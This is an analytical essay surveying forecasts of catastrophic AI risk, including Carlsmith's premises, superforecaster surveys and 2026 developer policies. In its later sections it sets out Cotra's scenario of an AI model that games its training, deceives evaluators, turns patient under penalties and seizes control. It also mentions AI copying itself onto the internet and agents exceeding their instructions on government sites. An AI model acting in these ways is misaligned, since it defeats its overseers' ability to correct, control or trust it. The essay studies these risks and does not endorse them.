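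Anonymous 1 also suggested that developers might need better control over an AI's decisions to make it more capable. If so, an uncontrollable system would often be a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and fewer people would want to deploy it. Wallace similarly suspected that understanding an AI's goals is closely connected with knowing how to build an APS system at all. Such a connection would help most against systems that are obviously hard to control, and less against a system that is easy to direct in ordinary work and goes wrong only in rare circumstances.

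### Whether early failures would stop later deployments

Several reviewers disagreed about how much warning shots would help. Anonymous 1 thought warning shots and the corrections that followed would usually prevent high-impact failures, and gave the premise about such failures only 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave it 90%. He thought a lot of the optimism about AI depended on warning shots, but that there were many ways a suitable one might not occur, and that society might respond badly even if one did.

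Nanda suggested making warning shots a separate factor. As an invented example, suppose there is a 70% chance of a clear warning, and a 50% chance that people respond well enough if they get one. Warnings would then prevent disaster 35% of the time, the same as with a 50% chance of a warning and a 70% chance of a good response. Society should work mainly on its response in the first case, and on detecting problems early in the second. A single probability for High-Impact Failures doesn't distinguish the two cases.

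Soares was pessimistic about both parts. He thought few systems would be able to cause a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, so AI progress might skip that range. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He estimated that the coronavirus had cost about $10 trillion, yet he still didn't expect governments to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He thought this research had doubtful benefits and only a handful of academic defenders, whereas enormous business interests would defend AI.

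Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought people had reacted very differently to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He imagined an AI that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone could stop it. He could easily see this leading to research bans, intense international cooperation, and even threats to bomb large computing centres.

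The two historical examples differ in how clearly people could identify the cause. People knew that a reactor had failed at Chernobyl, while scientists still dispute whether the coronavirus came from a laboratory. If a strong response depends on clear blame, an AI openly attacking people would be a much more effective warning than a slow financial loss in which an AI played an unclear part.

Anonymous 2 suggested that misuse of AI might provide the warning. A criminal might cause a disaster with an obedient system, leading governments to impose controls before a misaligned system did anything comparable. Whether this helped would depend on the controls. Rules about who may use a powerful system, for example, would do little to stop a trusted company from deploying a system it misunderstood.

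In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate, imagined that after a frightening but contained failure, people would stop building such systems for a while and use narrower AI to help solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith agreed that weaker systems could help, but said a worldwide halt to a profitable industry would require a great deal of coordination. The system that failed would also have to be frightening enough to cause the halt but too weak to succeed, and he thought few systems might fall into that range. This was a milder version of Soares's argument.

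Aschenbrenner and Anonymous 1 were both optimistic about correcting failures, but this optimism affected their estimates for different premises. Anonymous 1 gave High-Impact Failures 10% and the next premise, Disempowerment, 90%. Aschenbrenner kept High-Impact Failures at 65% and put Disempowerment at 20%, because he expected other AI systems, rival countries and control over computing hardware to keep a dangerous system in check. A low figure for High-Impact Failures may therefore mean that the reviewer expects people to deploy misaligned systems and catch the problem in time, rather than refuse to deploy them.

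### Power that people hand over

Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to pay more attention to the possibility that people voluntarily give AI systems power. Aschenbrenner described a version he found implausible, in which competitive pressure leads everyone to adopt systems that seem harmless and gradually give them more control, including control of the armed forces. Ten years later, the systems reveal that they have been lying and take over. The systems would have to behave well through extensive testing and years of use, and rival powers such as China would have to adopt the same or very similar systems.

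Carlsmith thought it more likely that many systems would gain influence over time than that one system would deceive the whole world. He thought these systems would probably take much of their power without anyone giving it to them. For instance, an AI might copy itself onto the internet, start earning money, and become one more problem the world has to live with because people never manage to remove it. He also wasn't sure how much deception this scenario requires, since some people would knowingly use a dangerous system if it was profitable.

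Aschenbrenner doubted that so many different systems would fail in the same way. Carlsmith thought there was an obvious reason they might all be misaligned, even without cooperating with one another. If nobody had worked out how to align APS systems, everyone building them would build misaligned ones.

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith said he expected developers to try systems in limited settings, learn what went wrong, and withdraw them when they saw problems. He warned against picturing deployment as one press of a big red button. Each extension of a system's influence would carry its own risk. So even a direct question about the probability of deployment would have been hard to answer unless it specified how widely people had to use a system, and how much they had to let it do, for it to count as deployed.

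Tarsney's 40% for High-Impact Failures was low partly because he was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding them. He also thought that in some futures where AI systems disempower humans, people might have been wrong to refuse them power. Carlsmith thinks some AI systems might have moral status and that humans might eventually be right to give them power intentionally, in which case refusing to deploy or empower a system could sometimes be a mistake. Tarsney still gave an 80% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if it came about as the premises describe.

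### How much weight the panel can bear

Twelve reviewers are too few for the median to mean much, and Open Philanthropy didn't choose them at random. Several had spent years thinking about AI risk, which gave them relevant knowledge but may also have made them more worried than other experts. The range of answers is more informative than the median, because well-informed people read the same argument and disagreed by a factor of more than a million.

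The reviewers may also have been answering somewhat different questions. Garfinkel wasn't sure how serious a system's power-seeking had to be to count, so he assumed some minimum level. He also struggled to picture a trillion dollars of damage from AI, which could come from a pandemic, a financial crash, the collapse of a valuable company, or a policy that slowed economic growth. These would imply very different levels of danger. He would rather have skipped High-Impact Failures and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly.

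Carlsmith accepted that the High-Impact Failures premise was ambiguous. He noted that AI systems might even outgrow human institutions without damaging anything, for example by building a very successful economy of their own and expanding into space much faster than humans. In that case, people could deploy misaligned systems and eventually lose control of the future without the premise ever coming true.

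Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wasn't on the panel, had similar trouble with this premise. In the Alignment Newsletter, he reported that he had entered his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's and got an overall risk of 3%. He then decided that his estimate for High-Impact Failures was too low and raised the total to about 4%. If he changed nothing else, that estimate must have risen by about a third, although the rounding makes this very approximate.

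The reviews are also old. Aschenbrenner described his views as of July 2021, and Carlsmith had published every review except Levinstein's before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The ten reviewers from 2021 wrote before Carlsmith raised his own estimate. Garfinkel later commented that 0.4% was lower than he would have guessed, but he didn't give a new figure for it or for any of the premises.

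Thorstad returned to the subject in 2026 with a paper that helps explain how someone can expect misaligned systems to be deployed and still see little danger. He accepts that developers may fail to detect some flaws in a system's goals, because AI systems are hard to interpret and may have reasons to hide their goals. But he distinguishes these flaws from the drastic misalignment that he thinks a catastrophe requires. One form of drastic misalignment is "rapid swamping", where an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

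He doesn't think the usual examples of AI failure come close to this. Many involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys and then ignored the chests they were supposed to open. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it said no and explained why that would be wrong. This is some evidence that a modern system can understand an instruction without taking it absurdly literally. It is much weaker evidence that the system would be safe to deploy, since a misaligned system acting to gain people's trust would give the same answer.

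## What superforecasters and forecasting studies found

Carlsmith's first reviewers were mostly philosophers and people who worked on AI. The same questions then went to a second group, superforecasters, who were chosen for their strong records in forecasting tournaments, where questions usually resolve within months or a few years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, to collect the superforecasters' reviews and predictions. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when the exchange collapsed.

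### Good Judgment's project

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters filled in a survey very similar to the one sent to the earlier reviewers. Ten counted as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The survey also included a question about whether splitting the argument into premises had lowered their overall estimates.

The superforecasters worked alone at first. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could work as a team, challenge one another and change their answers. Other superforecasters could also add forecasts there. Good Judgment reopened the questions for a last round of updates in May 2023. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

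| Premise | Median working alone, 2022 | Final median, May 2023 | Carlsmith, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 67.5% | 80% | 65% |
| Incentives | 85% | 90% | 80% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 50% | 58% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% | 95% |
| *Overall risk* | *0.3%* | *1%* | *5%* |

The superforecasters ended up more confident than Carlsmith that people would be able to build APS systems, have strong incentives to do so, and find them hard to align, but much less confident that great harm would follow. Their medians for the first four premises multiply to about 10%, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%, so most of the difference in the totals comes from the last two.

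The six final medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the median overall estimate was 1%. These figures don't have to match, because the median answer to each question can come from a different person. Some forecasters also gave overall estimates that didn't match the product of their own six answers. In the first round, one AI expert put the overall risk at 5%, but that person's answers multiply to about 0.007%.

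The effect of the group discussion is hard to determine because new people had joined by the final round and OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime. The median for High-Impact Failures fell only from 30% to 25%, while the medians for the two premises after it fell much further.

### Low answers don't have to mean restraint

The first-round answers on High-Impact Failures ranged from 0.001% to 100%. Seven of the 21 forecasters gave less than 10%, and only two gave more than Carlsmith's 65%.

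The premise covers both deployment and damage, so the forecaster who gave it 100% must have thought deployment was certain if the earlier premises held, and the one who gave it 80% must have thought deployment was at least 80% likely.

As with the earlier reviewers, the low answers do not usefully limit the chance of deployment. One AI expert gave 100% for Alignment Difficulty and 0.001% for High-Impact Failures. This combination is consistent with either great trust in companies' restraint or a belief that the damage would never come close to a trillion dollars.

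The published reviews leave out some of the most sceptical forecasters. Seventeen allowed Good Judgment to publish their reviews, and four declined. Three of those four had given 7% or less for High-Impact Failures, including the person who gave 0.001%.

The AI experts gave a higher median probability than the non-experts for Alignment Difficulty (65% compared with 40%) but a lower one for High-Impact Failures (13.5% compared with 40%). Multiplying each person's two answers gives a median of about 10% for the experts and 11% for the non-experts, compared with 26% for Carlsmith. The two groups mostly disagreed about where the argument was weak, and hardly at all about how likely both premises were to be true. With so few people in each group, the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

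Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. The superforecasters' final median estimates were a 12% chance that AGI will exist by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI exists by 2070, they saw a 6% chance that by 2200 people will lose control of it and humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives a risk of 2.4%, more than double their answer for the six premises. The later deadline might explain some of the difference. The question also doesn't require anyone to deploy the system, so it covers an AI that escapes from a laboratory.

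Carlsmith thought it odd to estimate a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 but an 80% chance of APS systems by then. Both estimates could be right because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure that the difference justified such a large gap.

### Why Carlsmith moved only a little

Carlsmith found the written arguments unpersuasive. He was also unsure how far to defer to superforecasters' numbers on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven, and he had already taken into account that he was more worried than many thoughtful people who had looked at the subject. He saw even less reason to defer on the 40% for Catastrophe, because he thought this premise was largely a matter of ethics.

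He also saw reasons to move towards the superforecasters' estimates. If higher estimates would have made him more worried, lower ones ought to make him less worried. Good forecasters may also be best at judging how much weight each consideration deserves, which is difficult to explain in a written review, so their forecasts could be good even if their written arguments are weak.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. Carlsmith took this as further evidence that superforecasters reach lower numbers than he does even after engaging with the arguments in some depth.

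One participant in the tournament objected to that description, saying that "barely any arguing happened" in their subgroup and that the estimates involved much less effort than readers of the published accounts would assume. Another, who had put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many people had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%, which the organisers' materials mentioned, as the highest answer a sensible person could give. That could explain why few people went above 10%, but not why the typical superforecaster stayed below 1%.

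### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute's next project tested whether people would agree more if they had longer to argue. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, held in April and May 2023, in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned side had eleven experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism movement.

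The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts, and arguing online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their forecasts had barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

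Six concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They had become more optimistic about how society would respond, which could mean they expected fewer reckless deployments, better control of systems already in use, or both.

Rosenberg and colleagues counted only extinction or an extreme and practically permanent collapse as an existential catastrophe. A future where AI systems run everything and billions of people live comfortably but without power wouldn't count, although it could satisfy Carlsmith's premises. The difference in definitions may therefore explain some of the gap between the sceptics' 0.12% and Carlsmith's 5%.

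The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. A good crux has a real chance of going either way, and its answer would change the estimate a lot. Suppose someone who puts the risk at 25% thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would drop to 6.2% if it happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. This is quite a large change, but learning the answer is only about 5% as informative as learning whether AI will cause the catastrophe.

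One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would affect their views. The concerned group would be less worried if testers found no such abilities by 2030.

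The two sides disagreed about four things in particular:

- how soon AI will be far more capable than people at everything that matters
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

A sceptic who doubts that an AI could kill everyone can still expect people to deploy misaligned systems. The last item would cover doubts about deployment, but also confidence that people could contain a system after its release. The item about goals is closer to Carlsmith's Alignment Difficulty.

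The sceptics didn't generally expect people to keep powerful AI out of use. One of them wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics saw a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction, population collapse or widespread misery, and the concerned group saw a 40% chance. Much of the disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and slow change would also give people more time to notice a bad system and withdraw it.

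The Forecasting Research Institute also mentions a question about whether AI could independently write and deploy other AI. That question is about AI capabilities, whereas the deployment step mostly concerns people's decisions.

### Questions about warning shots and society's response

The Institute's other study is more useful here because its questions describe particular events. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 forecasting questions based on the interviews. After a quick first round, they asked eight sceptical superforecasters and eleven concerned experts to consider some of these questions more carefully. On average, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 0.25%,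 and the experts put it at about 17%.

For each event, the forecasters estimated how likely it was and what their probability of extinction would be if it happened. Dividing the second number by their original probability of extinction gives a risk multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means the event would double a forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction. The table shows the average answers to the questions most relevant to deployment or society's response.

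| Event | Super-forecasters: chance | Super-forecasters: multiplier | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting certain homes or jobs (by 2030) | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a top laboratory's AI was deceptive (by 2030) | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
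| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own (by 2030) | 35% | 1.0 | 54% | 1.6 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power (by 2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk of a repeat (by 2050) | 6% | 23.2 | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI systems do the whole job of some top executives, or research productivity exceeds its 1930 level (by 2050) | 21% | 1.3 | 46% | 1.2 |
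| Spending on AI computing is high, experts agree alignment is very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention (by 2070) | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |

These averages are fragile because only four to six experts answered each question, so one unusual answer can dominate. For the first event, one superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.1% to 10%, while the others' estimates hardly changed on average. McCaslin and colleagues warn against putting much weight on the ratings.

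None of the 15 questions in the main ratings isolates the deployment of misaligned systems. Two of the events in the table, letting AI spend money and letting it run companies, involve giving AI more to do, but neither changed the superforecasters' estimates much. This makes sense, because people might give those jobs to well-behaved systems. So a forecast of how widely people will use AI can't replace a forecast of whether they will use misaligned AI.

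The last event in the table comes closest to the circumstances in which Carlsmith worries about deployment, with a hard technical problem, a lot of money and little political attention. It more than quadrupled the experts' estimates of extinction, on average, but raised the superforecasters' by only about a third. Similarly, the superforecasters in Good Judgment's project thought Alignment Difficulty was more likely than Carlsmith did, but thought it much less likely to lead to great damage.

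Warning shots can raise people's estimates of AI risk because they are evidence that AI is dangerous, although Carlsmith treats them as a reason for hope. The concerned experts nearly doubled their estimate of extinction in response to AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life. In the adversarial collaboration, however, the concerned group said a series of increasingly serious warning shots, with many deaths or great damage, would lower their estimate, mostly because they expected people to react.

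The type of warning could explain the difference. A government might get used to an AI that wrongly freezes bank accounts, but would find it much harder to ignore one that killed thousands of people. The small number of experts could also explain it.

Carlsmith's estimate of High-Impact Failures already assumes that alignment is difficult, so within his framework a warning shot is less surprising, and its effect on people's behaviour matters more. Adjusting his 65% with a multiplier from the table would risk counting that difficulty twice.

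In early 2024, seven of the sceptical superforecasters considered combinations of four events: the first in the table, the shutdown of a power-seeking AI, the deaths of over a million people with an ineffective response, and experts judging that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap and practical to make. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction had risen to 0.94%, mainly because two of them had become more worried since the previous summer. If all four events happened, it would rise to about 10%, roughly as high as some of the AI experts' estimates. If none did, it would fall by about two-thirds.

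### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys have larger panels, but they don't give a separate probability for people deploying a misaligned system either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a three-round survey in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. Assuming the world carries on as usual, they gave 18 of these a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, by 2030. The project's web page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists AI systems pursuing unintended goals among the risks it discusses. The experts also put competitive dynamics among the five most severe sources of harm over the next five years. Competition is one of Carlsmith's main reasons for expecting risky deployments, but a rating of the harm it causes doesn't show how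 often it would lead a company to release a misaligned system.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the panel considered major risks in May and June 2026.

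The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. But a cyberattack or a mistake in a power grid's control system could count as such an event, even if no misaligned objectives were involved. The threshold for financial damage is also a tenth of Carlsmith's. The 70% therefore doesn't show that superforecasters have come to share his view of High-Impact Failures.

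The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress was more dangerous because policymakers and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before one this large happened. Carlsmith's reviewers had much the same dispute over warning shots.

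In this survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some who expected a restriction sooner pointed to Anthropic voluntarily withholding its Mythos model as a sign that AI had already become dangerously capable. Others expected one later because they thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, and because governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

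Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this suspension because Anthropic had already released both models. Even a restriction that did count might be unrelated to misalignment. For example, a government could block an obedient system because criminals might use it for cyberattacks. The developer could also keep using a blocked system internally unless the order covered internal use.

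## Estimates that assume developers race ahead

The forecasting surveys did not separate the chance of deployment from other uncertainties. Some authors instead assume that companies keep building and releasing more powerful AI, and estimate how likely a catastrophe would then be. To compare this conditional probability with an overall estimate such as Carlsmith's, a reader has to combine it with the chance that companies do behave this way.

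### Cotra's three assumptions

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, gives a detailed argument of this kind. By transformative AI she means AI that sets off an explosion of progress in science and technology. By takeover she means a coup or uprising by AI systems, possibly a violent one. She argues that takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

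- *Racing forward.* AI companies aggressively train the most powerful models they can. They don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined, if the models were so inclined.
- *HFDT scales far.* HFDT stands for "human feedback on diverse tasks", a way of training AI. Companies can get from today's models to ones that advance science on their own by using this method with bigger models and harder tasks.
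- *Naive safety effort.* Companies work hard to make their models behave well in everyday situations, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

"More likely than not" is the only probability she attaches to takeover. It could mean 51% or 95%.

Cotra doesn't claim that the first and third assumptions are true. In her experience, conversations about the chance of takeover often turn to whether people would heed warning signs or build such powerful systems at all. She wanted to set that topic aside and examine what would happen without special precautions. She left relaxing the assumptions to later posts by her colleague Holden Karnofsky. *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on the same blog, similarly argues that disaster is likely if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures.

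HFDT combines techniques that companies were already using in 2022. A model first learns to predict what comes next in text and video, then to imitate what people do at a computer. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and gradually changes to get higher rewards. Some rewards come from people's judgements and some from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs.

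A company making the naive safety effort still takes precautions. It can hire more thoughtful evaluators, train the model on a wider range of situations, make it explain its choices, and tempt it to misbehave in order to penalise it. Cotra leaves out two kinds of safety work that she thinks might help more but that nobody had yet used successfully on leading models. One is to give feedback on a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour. The other is to use advanced methods to help human supervisors keep up with a system that knows more than they do.

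### From training to takeover

Cotra tells the argument as a story about a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex has to be good at making creative plans in unfamiliar situations because Magma wants to sell or use that ability. Alex also comes to understand its own position very well, because its training on programming, AI research and long conversations with people gives it plenty of evidence that it is a model in training and that its evaluators have particular biases.

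That knowledge helps Alex get rewards. When the evaluators are wrong, Alex gets more reward by agreeing with them than by telling the truth. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by keeping quiet or presenting the finding gently. Cotra calls this general strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to the people giving the rewards, and disregards what they really want whenever that gets it more reward.

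Magma's safety work changes how Alex games its training but does not stop it. If Magma hires better evaluators, Alex does best by appealing to their biases. If Magma sets traps, Alex does best by estimating how likely each opportunity is to be a trap. Complete honesty would at best do as well as gaming the training, and only if the training contained no situation in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would work better. This behavior causes little direct harm in the laboratory, and many employees and politicians also tell people what they want to hear.

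Then Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex and gives them internet access and research to do. The copies design better chips, earn money to buy more hardware and improve their own software, so there are soon more and better copies. Magma's researchers lose track of what is happening. Cotra compares them to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. The researchers still hand out rewards, but increasingly based on crude signs such as rising profits.

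Seizing control now becomes a way for Alex to get more reward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that cooperating earns it an average of 80 points out of 100, a successful takeover would earn the full 100, and a failed attempt would earn nothing. An attempt has the higher expected reward once its chance of success is above 80%. If Magma catches an early attempt and sets the penalty for failure at 1,000 points, the break-even chance rises to about 98%. The penalty makes Alex wait longer, but a safe enough opportunity would still be worth taking. Cotra likewise argues that punishing the attempts people catch selects for patience.

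A model trained on reward might not end up pursuing reward, just as evolution selected people for having descendants but left them wanting money, company and prestige. Cotra doesn't find this very comforting, because whatever Alex's goals turned out to be, it could probably pursue them better if people couldn't retrain it or switch it off. She accepts that Alex might sincerely want to help people. But it would have had to play the training game anyway to earn high rewards, so its behaviour in the laboratory would look the same as if it had any of many other goals.

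### Deployment as part of the premise

Cotra argues that Alex is, in Carlsmith's terms, practically PS-misaligned and superficially attractive to deploy, but she assumes that Magma releases it. In her setup, a racing company doesn't stop short of dangerous capability, and a company making a naive safety effort is satisfied once its model passes the tests. The probability of deployment is close to 100% given these assumptions, but this is not an estimate of how likely deployment is in the real world.

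Her story adds to Carlsmith's account of why people might deploy a misaligned system. Several of his reasons involve people who are reckless, selfish or under pressure from competitors, but Magma needn't be any of these. Cotra thinks ordinary safety methods would remove most of the problems that make a product hard to sell, such as prejudiced speech or deleting a customer's code. A company that cared a lot about safety in general, but wasn't worried about a coup, would probably feel that releasing Alex was responsible.

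Cotra's story makes several simplifications, including a clean break between laboratory and deployment. She expected AI to improve more slowly, with many specialised models that keep learning while people use them and no clear line between deploying one model and training the next. In that case, there might never be a single decision to deploy the dangerous system, because people would extend the role of a system they already relied on. The story also leaves out the possibility that Alex escapes during training, which she considers plausible and which would raise the risk.

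### Objections and Cotra's replies

If it's possible to build enormously powerful AI, Cotra expects somebody to race for it, perhaps an authoritarian government, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. She is much less optimistic than the many safety researchers who hope that companies will push ahead only until they reach a dangerous level of capability and then slow down. She thinks worldwide coordination is possible but would take a lot of preparation. This is a judgement about politics, and she says her full reasons for it are beyond the scope of her post.

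Cotra also argues that a company might not change course after catching its model doing something alarming, because the evidence could stay ambiguous for years. Like Carlsmith, she points out that training that reduces bad behaviour may only have taught the model to avoid what people test for. People would have strong reasons to choose the comforting interpretation, because the same models might be curing diseases and giving their owners a large military or commercial lead. Shutting the model down might also just lead to a competitor releasing a similar one.

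I think this reply is stronger about ambiguous warnings than about clear ones.

In the story, Magma responds to a clear warning by adding more penalties because the naive-effort assumption requires it to. A real company could respond in other ways, such as withdrawing the model.

Other critics doubt that training would produce a model like Alex. They suggest that honesty may be simpler to learn than deceit, or that a model willing to hurt people may be as rare as a human psychopath. Cotra thinks it would be risky to rely on training to favour honesty when dishonesty reliably gets more reward. She also rejects the comparison with psychopaths, because the copies of Alex would be under the almost total control of a group that didn't share their values, and ordinary people in that position might well revolt. She isn't certain of any of this, and says she isn't confident even in her narrow conditional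 claim.

AI systems might also help supervise one another. Robert Wiblin, introducing a later interview with Cotra, writes that every major AI company plans to use AI to work out how to make AI safe. In 2022, Cotra thought models almost as capable as Alex might supervise it better than people could, but that it would be hard to turn this into a workable plan and there might be little time to try.

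These objections affect different parts of an estimate. Someone who expects companies to pause can accept everything Cotra says about Alex and still think takeover unlikely, because her assumptions would rarely come true. But anyone who thinks training favours honesty has to disagree with her claim that takeover is "more likely than not" under those assumptions.

### From a conditional figure to an overall one

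To get an overall probability, an estimator needs the risk in futures where companies don't race as well as in those where they do:

P(takeover) = P(racing) × P(takeover given racing) + P(no racing) × P(takeover given no racing)

Suppose there is a 60% chance that companies race, a 50% risk of takeover if they do, and a 10% risk if they don't. The overall risk is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, or 34%. It would be 42% if the chance of racing were 80%, and 26% if that chance were 40%. With these numbers, each ten-point increase in the chance of racing adds four points to the overall risk.

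The 50% estimate is based on the assumption that a racing company deploys its system. Anyone who thinks some racing companies would hold a system back needs a lower figure for the racing branch.

Cotra's conclusion depends on more than racing. Suppose there is a 60% chance of racing, a 50% chance that HFDT scales far if companies race, and a 60% chance of a naive safety effort if both hold. All three assumptions hold in only 18% of futures. With a 50% risk in those futures and 10% in all the others, the total risk is about 17%, half the earlier answer. Applying Cotra's figure to every future with racing would extend it to many cases she didn't discuss.

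The same arithmetic can test whether two estimates are compatible. Carlsmith's 2021 premise figures imply a 5.4% chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by 2070. If the risk by 2070 is over 50% when all Cotra's assumptions hold, anyone who accepts both figures must give those assumptions less than about an 11% chance of holding. But her argument has no deadline, so someone could give them a higher chance if they expect some of the takeovers to happen after 2070.

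A newer estimate comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Ryan Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 35%, and stresses that this is unconditional. He puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong during the development of AI at about 50%, which includes the 35%. The other 15 points cover cases such as people using AI to seize power and then doing terrible things with that power. A company couldn't prevent those cases by refusing to deploy misaligned systems, because an obedient system would work just as well for seizing power.

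Greenblatt's 35% is very close to the 34% in the illustration, but people could reach it in different ways. If the risk without racing is 10%, someone who thinks racing is 60% likely must put the risk given racing at about 52% to reach 35%, while someone who thinks racing is 90% likely must put it at about 38%. The second person is more pessimistic about whether companies will race but more optimistic about what happens if they do.

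The 40-point gap between the two branches in the illustration is not a reliable measure of the benefit of stopping a race, because the futures without racing may differ in other ways. Governments might be more competent in them, for example, which would also lower the risk from other sources. Or companies might have slowed down because they had seen frightening evidence that alignment was hard, in which case the risk could stay high anyway.

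### Whether developers are racing in 2026

One of the clearest signs of racing is that the AI company Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

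Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might become less safe. According to Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This closely resembles Cotra's reason for doubting that companies would pause. But dropping a promise to pause doesn't commit the company to carrying on, and Semafor describes the new policy as replacing a single trigger with more flexible responses.

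Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI has paused training twice. The first pause came in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face. The second came in September, while the company was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

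A company racing as hard as possible wouldn't have paused. The pauses also show that warnings can change a developer's behaviour before there is anything close to a trillion dollars of damage. But Cotra's racing assumption is about whether companies stop before their models could defeat humanity. A company could pause many times, fix the problem it had noticed each time, and still build a model that could do so. If the new safeguards mostly penalise the behaviour that people caught, they are the kind of response she expects to make a model more patient.

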